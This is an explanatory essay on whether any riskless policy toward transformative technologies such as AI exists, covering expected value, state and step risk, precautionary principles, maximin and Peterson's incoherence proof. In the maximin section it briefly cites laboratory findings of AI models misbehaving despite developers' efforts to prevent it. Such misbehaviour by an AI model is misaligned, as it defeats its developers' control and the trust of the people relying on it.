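# Whether a riskless approach to transformative technology is possible, and how to weigh haste against caution

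## What riskless, reckless and cautious mean

A transformative technology is one that can change a society in ways that nobody can practically undo. Common examples are nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and researchers usually have to decide whether to develop such a technology, how fast, and with what safeguards before anyone knows how dangerous it is. A riskless policy, or zero-risk policy, would permit only options with no chance of serious harm. Its critics argue that no such options exist, since delay and prohibition leave other dangers unaddressed.

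Debates on the subject often conflate whether anyone can eliminate the risk, how much risk is tolerable, and who may impose it on whom. Showing that every option carries some danger does not show that a particular danger is small enough to accept, and a danger that a volunteer may accept for herself can still be wrong to impose on a stranger. In the encyclopedia article *Risk*, Shrader-Frechette (1998) likewise treats the conditions for imposing a risk on society as a separate ethical issue from who should define the risk and who should evaluate it. She adds that people tend to have less choice about risks to a whole society, such as those from a liquefied gas plant, than about risks from their own diet.

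The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a case in which the option with the lower total risk may be less fair. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix the leak, and he has a 0.9 chance of dying if he goes in. The alternative is to vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, so anyone who only counts expected deaths would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

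Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because any resident of a town could then stop their neighbours from driving there. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Hansson suggests starting from a right not to be exposed to risks that other people create, and allowing exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, I may put you at risk by driving because you may do the same to me. A new technology meets this condition only if its benefits reach the people it endangers, which an estimate of the total risk cannot show.

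### Irreversible change

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines transformative AI by its potential to cause practically irreversible change, and distinguishes three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could change a single domain, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life. Radically transformative AI could bring a shift on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definitions refer to potential because nobody can be sure in advance how much change a system will bring. Other writers use "transformative" only for the top level. For example, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a definition that requires a transition comparable to those revolutions.

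Irreversibility matters because it removes the usual remedy for mistakes. Before air bags came into mass use around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes, with dummies representing infants, pregnant women and adults of many weights. The bags still caused a considerable number of mostly minor injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that engineers then studied the real accidents and made such injuries much rarer and milder. Learning from accidents in this way works when the first failures are survivable and the product can be changed afterwards.

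### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

In everyday speech, a risk is a bad event that may happen. Engineers often use the word for the probability of that event. Professional risk analysts usually use it for the event's expected value, which is its probability multiplied by some measure of the harm, such as the number of deaths. If an option has several possible outcomes, its expected value is the sum of their values, each multiplied by its probability.

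Decision theorists use "risk" in yet another way: a decision is "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or known only roughly. Strictly speaking, only textbook cases such as fair dice qualify as risk, and Hansson concludes that almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty. Some are still far more uncertain than others. A manufacturer with long records of how often a component fails can treat the failure rate as known, whereas an expert's estimate for a new type of component needs constant revision. Estimates of the danger from a technology that does not yet exist are even less reliable. A figure such as "a 1% chance of catastrophe" is a simplification that lets people calculate, and they have to be ready to give it up.

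Expected value also leaves out the special aversion to large disasters that many people include in caution. Compare a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected tolls are 0.001 and 0.0005 deaths, so the second gamble is better by expected value. A person who especially wants to avoid large disasters may still prefer the first.

The usual defence of the rule is that it works out well over many cases. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred people a year will survive who would otherwise have died. Hansson points out that unique or very rare events do not average out in this way, and that something like a nuclear war would not do so even if people made every decision by expected value. The first deployment of a transformative technology looks much more like a nuclear war than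 like seat belts in this respect. One can still use expected value there, but must justify it by something other than its results over many cases.

Caution is also different from pessimism, because it concerns choices rather than beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, a pessimist gives bad outcomes a higher probability than the most plausible estimate does. A cautious person tends to choose the option with the smallest probability of the worst outcomes, even when another option has a somewhat higher expected value. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about what to do if one is more cautious than the other.

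### Danger that stays, danger that builds up

Baseline risk is the chance of harm that people face if nobody develops the technology, or while its developers delay. Residual risk is the risk left once all the chosen safeguards are in place. Engineers can sometimes remove a hazard altogether, for instance by replacing a flammable material with one that does not burn. But as long as the flammable material stays in the building, an unforeseen chain of events can set it alight despite the safeguards. Adding safeguards also reduces risk less than it would if their failures were independent. Three safety valves that each fail one time in 1,000 would then all fail together one time in a billion, but a fire in the hall where they stand could destroy all three.

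Analysts use the hazard rate to compare dangers that last for different lengths of time. It is the chance per unit of time that a harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is slightly lower, about 11%, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

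If we divide a period with cumulative hazard H into n short steps of equal hazard, the chance of avoiding the harm in one step is about 1 − H/n, and the chance of avoiding it in all of them is about (1 − H/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this product approaches e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, so the probability that the harm occurs at some point is 1 − e^(−H). This probability is close to H when H is small, but well below it when H is large. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month over ten years gives a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which cannot be a probability, while the formula gives about 70%.

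Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), although a few mentions of the distinction predate the book, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. State risk grows with the time spent in a situation. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes from making a particular advance, however fast people make it.

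McAleese argues that postponing superintelligent AI would lower the step risk, because researchers would have longer to make the system safe, while state risks such as nuclear war would keep accumulating. In Gan's model, slowing down leaves the step hazard unchanged and only adds months of state hazard. The two accounts are compatible, because in both of them safety research lowers the danger, and delay helps only to the extent that someone uses the extra time for that research. They differ on where the state risk comes from. McAleese is thinking mostly of dangers that would exist without the new technology and are therefore part of the baseline. Gan is thinking of AI models already in use, which have more chances to cause harm the longer they run.

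### When taking a risk is reckless

Critics of fast development often call it reckless, a word that criminal law defines carefully. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Someone who is unaware of such a risk, but ought to be aware of it, is negligent.

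Taking a risk, even a big one, is therefore not reckless in itself. The code's chief drafter gave an example in 1955 that appears in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*. A surgeon who performs an operation he knows is very likely to kill the patient is not reckless if he reasonably thinks the patient has "no other, safer chance". Recklessness depends on the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person who acts. The drafter admitted that no formula could fully settle the question and that a jury must ultimately judge the conduct.

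A developer who publicly estimates that its product could cause a catastrophe, and then builds it, is aware of the risk. The dispute is over whether the risk is justifiable, which depends largely on whether there is a safer option, including waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) likewise compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The comparison is more useful for judging how much risk is acceptable than for judging whether developers may impose it on others, because most people endangered by a new technology have no say comparable to a patient's usual right to refuse surgery.

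### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Its standard weak wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments that face such a threat must not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Principle 15 doesn't prohibit any activity, and it lets governments weigh what the measures cost.

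A strong wording appeared ten years earlier in the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which provides that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, compares nine formulations and calls this one very strong, since he reads it as stopping every activity whose hazards people do not fully understand. That reading goes a little too far, because the Charter's sentence is about activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature" and asks their proponents to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. MacLeod's quotation omits that part and changes "should" to the stronger "shall". Even so, hardly any new technology could meet the condition of full understanding at the start.

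Other strong versions shift the burden of proof. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reports a statement by scientists, lawyers and activists that the proponent of an activity should bear this burden. *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), by the American environmental group the Sierra Club, requires the proponent to prove "the harmlessness of the activity". It also repeats the Rio wording without the words "cost-effective". How demanding such a rule is depends on the proof it requires. MacLeod observes that some authors want proponents to prove that the risks are not unreasonable, while others want proof that no harm will result.

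The strong precautionary principle, in its plain form, forbids an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. Critics object that inaction could not pass the same test. The Wingspread statement gives that objection a basis, since it requires an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". Graded caution is a less absolute duty of care, whose strictness varies with the size, likelihood and reversibility of the harm and with the cost of preventing it. The British duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" is one legal form of it.

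### Five years of waiting

An invented example shows how the baseline risk can determine which choice is the cautious one. A technology is ready today, and deploying it carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Five more years of safety work would reduce that to 0.5%. Meanwhile, the world faces a baseline risk of an equally bad catastrophe, which a successful deployment would permanently remove.

Deploying now leaves a 99.0% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Waiting succeeds only if the world gets through the five years and the deployment then goes well. If the baseline risk is 0.3% a year, the cumulative hazard is 5 × 0.003 = 0.015, and the chance of getting through the wait is e^(−0.015), or about 98.5%. Multiplying by the 99.5% chance of a safe deployment gives 98.0%, which is one percentage point worse than deploying now. If the baseline risk is 0.05% a year, the chance of getting through the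 wait rises to 99.75%, and the overall chance of success is about 99.25%, which is better than deploying now.

| Baseline risk per year | Deploy now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.05% | 99.0% | 99.25% |

Neither option is riskless in any row. If the cautious choice is the one with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, caution means deploying at once in the top row and waiting in the bottom row. The two options are equally risky when the baseline risk is about 0.1% a year, because five years of it adds as much risk as the extra work removes.

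McAleese states the same rule for a single year of delay, where waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds to all the other risks. He guesses that a year of safety research lowers the AI risk by about one percentage point, though he calls this very uncertain. He compares this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that all natural threats to humanity's survival total about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year, which is a thousandth of the break-even rate in the example. If the catastrophe in question is the end of humanity, asteroids and volcanoes are far too rare to justify hurrying, so the case for haste has to rest on dangers that people create, such as engineered diseases.

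The result also depends on the assumptions. If a successful deployment did nothing about the baseline risk, waiting would be better at any baseline rate, because the world would face that risk either way. Waiting would be worse at any rate above zero if the five years of work added no safety. The halving is probably the least supported number in the example, because Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

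## The argument that no policy is free of risk, and the replies to it

In the example of the five-year wait, every option left some chance of catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that nearly all decisions about risk are like this, so a strong precautionary principle cannot tell anyone what to do. He thinks no reasonable person could reject weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration's. The strong version he criticizes requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He adds that the risk must have some minimal scientific plausibility, to exclude wild claims.

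### Why a strict rule forbids everything

The argument has five steps:

1. A strict precautionary rule forbids any step that carries a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Letting an activity go ahead carries such a risk.
3. Regulating or banning the activity carries such a risk too, and so does every measure in between.
4. The rule therefore forbids every option, including the regulation that it requires.
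5. A rule that forbids every option gives no guidance.

Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, sums up the problem by saying that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Regulation can create a risk by withholding something useful. Long testing before sale protects patients from bad drugs, but patients who need a good one may die while they wait. Regulation can also push people towards risky substitutes. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and some of the materials that replace asbestos can themselves cause cancer. Finally, regulation costs money, and some researchers think that very expensive rules shorten lives by making people poorer.

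Sunstein's example of arsenic in drinking water combines several of these effects. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10, and the dispute continued into George W. Bush's first year as president. Each year, the stricter limit would cost over $200 million and save between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some water companies, whose customers would then dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. The expense itself might also cause deaths. One estimate is that a life is lost for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending, and another puts the figure at $15 million, so $200 million would cause about 28 deaths by the first estimate and about 13 by the second.

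At the extremes, then, the stricter limit either saves 112 people a year and harms nobody, or saves 5 and kills 28. Both limits carry a plausible risk of deaths, so the strict rule forbids both. Sunstein does not endorse the estimates of lives lost per dollar, and he notes that researchers dispute the whole effect. But the argument holds even if the estimates are wrong, because a rule that applies to speculative dangers from arsenic must also apply to speculative dangers from regulation.

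Governments are cautious about some risks and relaxed about others. Sunstein cites research by Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, who found that Europe had been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease. Sunstein thinks this selectivity is unavoidable, because a society that is highly cautious about one risk has to accept others in exchange.

### Drawing a line above zero

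The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reaches a similar conclusion from everyday life. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the passengers refuse. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, since he faces a far greater danger whenever he crosses a street. He guesses that crossing a street even has a higher chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War.

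A person who refused every risk above zero could not leave the house or stay in it, because both carry some risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Martin Peterson has given a precise version of such a rule, which excludes any act with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some constant *c*. If *c* marks the boundary of serious harm, this is a zero-risk policy, and it leaves no options when every act has some chance of serious harm. Changing "non-zero" to "greater than 10⁻³⁰" may leave some acts available.

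Häggström applies the point to GPT-5, an AI model that OpenAI was about to release when he wrote. If the release had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, nobody would need to worry about it, so the highest acceptable probability must be above that. He then considers a one-in-a-million chance, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths with eight billion people alive. That seems a lot for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. He declines to name an exact limit but says his is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present danger, which he puts at tens of percent.

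Anyone who sets a limit on acceptable risk also has to specify what it covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a number separately to each new model. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

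### What does not follow

If the taxi waits at the bridge, another car might run into the back of it, so waiting has risks too. That doesn't show that waiting is as dangerous as jumping, or that the driver may jump. Comparing the dangers would require an estimate of both risks. Deciding whether the driver may jump would also depend on, among other things, what the jump achieves, whether there is another way across, and whether the passengers agree.

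The same gap appears when people use Sunstein's argument to defend a new technology. He shows that a zero-risk policy permits nothing, neither proceeding nor holding back. A person who says "delay is risky too, so we may as well proceed" assumes that the two risks are about equal, or that the risk of proceeding is small.

Comparing risks is also a separate judgement from accepting one. The riskier of two options can be acceptable if both risks are tiny and it brings a real benefit. Even the safest available option may be so dangerous that people should look hard for another before taking it.

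Even when every policy carries risk, the worst outcome of one can be far worse than the worst outcome of another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument of this kind about climate change, by the philosopher Catriona McKinnon. If people take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, they have wasted money they could have spent on something better. If they take none and the worst happens, survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible.

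The encyclopedia also reports a reply by Alan Randall, who accuses Sunstein of assuming that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of action and inaction are usually balanced. The first complaint is fair for many official versions of the principle, which mention only serious or irreversible damage. The second is mistaken, because a rule that forbids any plausible risk, large or small, blocks both action and inaction even when their risks are unequal. Balance matters only to someone who wants to argue further that haste is no worse than caution.

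A comparison can also go wrong by leaving out some of the people affected. Sunstein cites European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some imported food. The limits would prevent about one death a year in the European Union, where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%. The limits will seem cautious to a regulator who thinks only about European consumers, but not to the African farmers who would lose those sales.

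The strong precautionary principle can withstand these objections if it requires an activity's proponents to meet a standard of proof short of certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical reason to put the burden of proof on them. If an activity counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its proponents have an incentive not to look for dangers. Häggström likewise wants AI developers to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. Such a rule permits some activities, but whoever applies it should also consider what happens while the proponents gather their evidence.

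### Whether biased people need a coherent rule

Sunstein uses cognitive biases to explain why so many people think the strong principle gives guidance, if in fact it gives none. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, so a new danger matters more to them than a benefit they never had. They tend to think that nature is benign. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook less memorable ones, such as heat waves. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, or overlook a regulation's effects beyond the problem it is meant to solve. Someone who sees only one of the risks will think the principle clearly favors one course of action.

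Steve Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, uses this explanation to criticise Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear* (2005), which makes the same case. If bias hides some risks from everybody, people who apply the principle will not be paralysed, because they will never notice the risks that would have stopped them. Bias would also distort cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein prefers, because biased people would be listing the costs and benefits. To show that cost-benefit analysis is better for biased people, Sunstein would have to compare the policies they actually adopt under the principle with those the analysis recommends. Clarke finds no such comparison in the book.

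This is a good objection to the claim that people should give up the principle, but it doesn't make the principle coherent. A rule that works only because its users overlook some risks will give different answers to people who overlook different ones. Opponents of nuclear power could use it to ban reactors, and opponents of coal could use it to justify building them. Sunstein can reasonably say that this is reason enough to give the principle up, though he concedes that it has led to some good results when people applied it narrowly. Clarke thinks a more careful argument against the principle is promising if it includes evidence on how far people can overcome their biases.

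*Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review essay on Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, also finds merit in his critique but judges that his proposals do not solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis. It recommends reworking the precautionary principle instead of dropping it.

### Guarding against the worst case

One way to rework the principle is to treat it as maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, and it avoids the paralysis because it always picks an option unless there is a tie. But it gives silly results if applied everywhere, as a small example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Higher numbers in the example mean better outcomes.

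| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

The worst result is 6 for option A and 5 for option B, so A is the maximin choice. If scenario 1 has a probability of 99%, the expected values are 6.99 for A and 14.9 for B. Choosing A would then lower the expected value by almost eight points to improve the worst result by one.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The encyclopedia lists them as follows:

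1. The decision-makers do not know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very insecure estimates.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The guaranteed minimum must be acceptable. Buying insurance is one of Gardiner's examples. He also thinks his principle makes sense of the argument over climate change, where people mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold.

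Häggström says there are no reliable probabilities for the release of an AI system that might be able to take control away from people, which fits the first condition. His own estimate of tens of percent is a judgement that he expects others to contest. The third condition also holds, because the release could end in human extinction. The fourth is more disputed, but Häggström points to laboratory findings of AI models misbehaving despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, which makes the threat at least credible.

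The second condition is harder to apply. If the system is one more commercial product, most people would lose little by waiting a few months for it. If it could cure fatal diseases, people who are already ill would care a great deal about the gains. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery assumes that people are in roughly this position. The guaranteed minimum is also in doubt. Aaronson accepts some danger from AI partly because so many other things threaten humanity. If a nuclear war or an engineered disease could also kill everyone, the worst case is extinction whether or not anyone releases the system. Maximin then ranks the two options equally, however much the probability of extinction differs between them, unless someone excludes the other threats as unrealistic.

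Gardiner's principle therefore suits a short postponement much better than a permanent ban. It may be reasonable to ignore nuclear war when deciding about the next six months, but not about the next century.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, complains that the conditions make the choice too easy. He reads them as requiring a precaution that is sure to prevent the catastrophe at minimal cost. Many other decision rules would recommend the same precaution in such a case, so the case doesn't show what to do when the precaution is expensive or might fail. He thinks Gardiner escapes incoherence but arguably ends up with something trivial. This is a little harsh, because the encyclopedia's second condition allows a precaution to be expensive as long as people care little about what they give up. But Steel is right that in most difficult decisions about technology, people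 care about both sides. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, denying that any single decision rule can capture precaution.

Sunstein has objections to maximin too. He grants that planning for the worst case is sometimes sensible, as governments do with terrorism. But he worries that regulators who follow the rule would spend too much on the least understood dangers, because their worst cases look worse than those of dangers already measured. He would often rather put the effort into finding out the probabilities. That is good advice when the research is safe and quick, but it is less helpful when the only way to learn the probability is to run the risk.

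A rival rule, minimax regret, has an equal claim to be cautious. People who follow it minimise the largest shortfall from what they could have achieved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Hansson's in which the two rules disagree. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the harm that iron acetate does to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

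| | Only iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome is −17 if people add the chemical and −12 if they do nothing, so doing nothing is the better choice under maximin. Minimax regret depends on the gap between the two rows in each column. Adding the chemical is never more than 5 points worse than doing nothing, but doing nothing is 7 points worse in the first column, so adding it is the better choice under minimax regret. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people miss by holding back. A supporter of fast development could cite minimax regret, a supporter of delay could cite maximin, and both could claim to be playing safe.

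### Precautions that must pass their own test

Häggström's threshold above zero does not fully answer Sunstein either. Steel points out that a fixed threshold of evidence stops the precautionary principle from applying to far-fetched dangers, but that the principle still contradicts itself whenever the evidence that the precaution would itself cause harm also meets the threshold.

Steel rejects two other quick replies. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger that matters in its context. On his view, a doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a serious side effect just because the decision was about something else. The other reply relies on the common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That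 might favour doing nothing over releasing a dangerous product, but it is a poor defence of regulation, because a government that imposes a rule is acting and so causes any deaths that result.

His own answer begins by treating the precautionary principle as a template with three adjustable parts: a harm condition (how bad the possible outcome must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence there must be for it), and the precaution itself. Each way of filling in the template gives a version of the principle, and people should choose a version that suits the problem.

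Steel limits the choice between versions of the precautionary principle with two requirements, which he together calls proportionality. Consistency means that a version must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that people should prefer the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have people first set a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent version.

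The arsenic dispute illustrates this. Setting private wells aside, suppose officials want a limit that could not plausibly cause more than 50 deaths a year. The old limit fails because it might cause 112. The stricter limit passes because, even on the worse estimate, the expense of meeting it would cause about 28. The same version of the principle therefore supports the stricter limit without also ruling it out. If an intermediate limit of 20 parts per billion also met the target and cost less, it would be the more efficient choice. If officials set the target at zero, both limits would fail because either might kill someone, and the paralysis Sunstein describes would return.

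The inconsistency also returns at a target of 20 deaths. The officials could then require better evidence. If the evidence for arsenic deaths is firmer than the evidence for deaths from regulatory spending, a stricter knowledge condition would count only the arsenic deaths, and the version would be consistent again. But the officials cannot raise the standard to proof, because Steel also requires that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when the threat is serious.

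Steel answers the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. He accepts that precautions carry risks of their own, but denies that the principle requires a response to every plausible risk. He concludes that the principle cannot justify a measure if no version of it can consistently recommend that measure, and gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible example.

But the answer depends on the safety target. Any target from 28 to 111 deaths leads to the stricter arsenic limit, while a target of 150 would leave the old one in place, and the two requirements don't specify which target officials should choose. The requirements also work only if the dangers on each side differ in some way. If building a technology and banning it could both plausibly end in catastrophe, and the evidence is equally thin for each, a total ban will fail the consistency test. More modest precautions,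 such as testing the technology before each wider release, may still pass.

Sunstein foresaw replies like this one and expected an amended principle to be less distinctive and to resemble a weighing of costs and benefits. Steel's efficiency requirement does compare costs, but only among precautions that already meet the target. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* counts both Steel's principle and Gardiner's among those that can prescribe a cautious choice where standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend something else.

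### Peterson's proof and its critics

Peterson calls the principle incoherent for a different reason. In a 2006 paper, he tries to prove that it conflicts with other conditions a rational person should accept, even if it never contradicts itself. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem sets out the proof and disputes it.

Peterson imagines a person choosing between acts, such as using a pesticide or not using it. The outcome of each act depends on facts that the person does not know. She has no exact probabilities, but she can say that one outcome is more likely than another. Some outcomes are bad enough to count as "fatal", which here just means that they lie beyond some cut-off point. Peterson's most general theorem concerns four conditions:

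- **The precautionary condition.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other act. This holds only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Archimedes.** If a good outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
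- **Dominance.** Do not prefer an act to another that turns out at least as well whatever the facts are.
- **Total order.** Preferences cover every pair of acts and never run in a circle. Nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.

The theorem is that nobody can satisfy all four conditions at once. Peterson concludes that we must reject the precautionary condition, and with it any use of the precautionary principle to choose between acts. He thinks the condition is so weak that all supporters of the principle must accept it.

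As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a very good outcome is worth 10, a good one 5 and a fatal one −45.

| | Very good (10) | Good (5) | Fatal (−45) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Act B | 30% | 62% | 8% | 2.5 |

Act B has a lower chance than act A of the very good outcome, but also a lower chance of the fatal one. For someone who goes by expected value, these two changes cancel out exactly, so she should be indifferent between A and B. The Archimedes condition requires that some such pair of changes exist. But if a 10% chance of the fatal outcome is sufficiently more than an 8% chance, the precautionary condition requires her to prefer B, which contradicts her indifference. Peterson's theorem uses all four conditions together and reaches its contradiction without exact probabilities.

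Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's proof but disputes its premises. He argues that the proof leaves out the cases that matter most. It assumes a decision-maker with a complete list of possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution is most useful when nobody has such a list. When chlorofluorocarbons came into use, for example, people were not considering damage to the ozone layer. A proof about known outcomes cannot show that the precautionary principle is incoherent in such cases.

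Boyer-Kassem also thinks that no supporter of precaution should accept Archimedes. Total order and dominance are standard in decision theory, but Peterson introduced Archimedes for this proof. The precautionary principle rests on the idea that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Archimedes assumes the opposite, since it lets a change in the chance of ordinary benefits make up for a change in the chance of a fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem adds that it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another, which would give even people who do not care about the precautionary principle a reason to reject Archimedes.

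His remaining objection is that the precautionary condition itself takes into account only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and a repair team that can try one of two methods. The first kills the team if any one of four devices explodes, and the second kills the team if a certain pipe bursts. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that each device has a 10% chance of exploding, that at most one can explode, and that the pipe has a 20% chance of bursting. The first method then has a 40% chance of killing the team, twice that of the second. But Peterson's condition favors the first method, because it compares the 10% chance for a single device with the 20% chance for the pipe.

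If someone instead describes the four explosions as one event with a 40% chance, the condition recommends the second method. A sensible rule's recommendation should not depend on how someone describes the danger. Boyer-Kassem concludes that Peterson has refuted something that defenders of precaution never believed. He conjectures, without proving it, that a better version would take account of every fatal outcome and be coherent.

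Anyone who relies on the objection to Archimedes, and so will not trade any increase in the chance of death for an ordinary benefit, could not drive to a concert. Peterson's condition avoids this result only because it excludes fatal outcomes of negligible probability, and neither the theorem nor the objections to it settle what probability counts as negligible. If the threshold is one in a million, the principle will forbid a great deal of new technology, but if it is one in a hundred, a developer could take a 0.9% chance of catastrophe without violating it.

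## When hoping for the best is reasonable

People who accept that every option carries some danger still have to choose one, and they often say that they are hoping for the best. On the simplest account, to hope for something is to want it while believing that it is possible but not certain. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, thinks this describes only a superficial kind of hope, which a person can have without doing anything about the outcome. He contrasts it with substantial hope, which means acting as if a desired outcome had a good chance, whatever one's exact estimate. He compares substantial hope to precaution, which he thinks has the same structure.

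### Planning for a higher price

Pettit's example of precaution is a homeowner who has agreed to pay a builder $100,000. The usual advice is to plan for about $110,000 when choosing furnishings and designs. She can still believe the job will cost $100,000, as long as she makes decisions as if the higher price were likely.

Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the job will cost the extra $10,000. Spending that money on furniture would give her 1 unit of benefit, and an overrun after she had spent it would do her L units of harm. The expected value of buying the furniture is 1 − 0.2L, so she should keep the money whenever L is greater than 5. If an overrun would be bad enough, she is right to plan for the higher price even though she thinks the lower one is four times as likely. A fixed assumption also keeps her from ordering a better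 kitchen when some material gets cheaper one morning, then canceling it when another price goes up.

When a person hopes, the uncertain outcome is one she wants, and the danger is that she may lose heart. If she thinks success is unlikely, she may stop trying and so make failure certain. Discouragement can do harm even when she can't control the outcome. Someone who expects a war, for example, may neglect other goals she could still achieve. Acting as if the prospects were good protects her from discouragement and from mood swings with each new piece of evidence.

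Pettit observes that many people find a 10% chance of success so depressing that they try less hard, which lowers the chance further. If they put their hope in success, they can "give success the 10 percent chance it really has". If discouragement would cut a person's chance to 3%, for example, hope adds seven percentage points, but it doesn't raise her chance above the 10% that her best efforts would give her.

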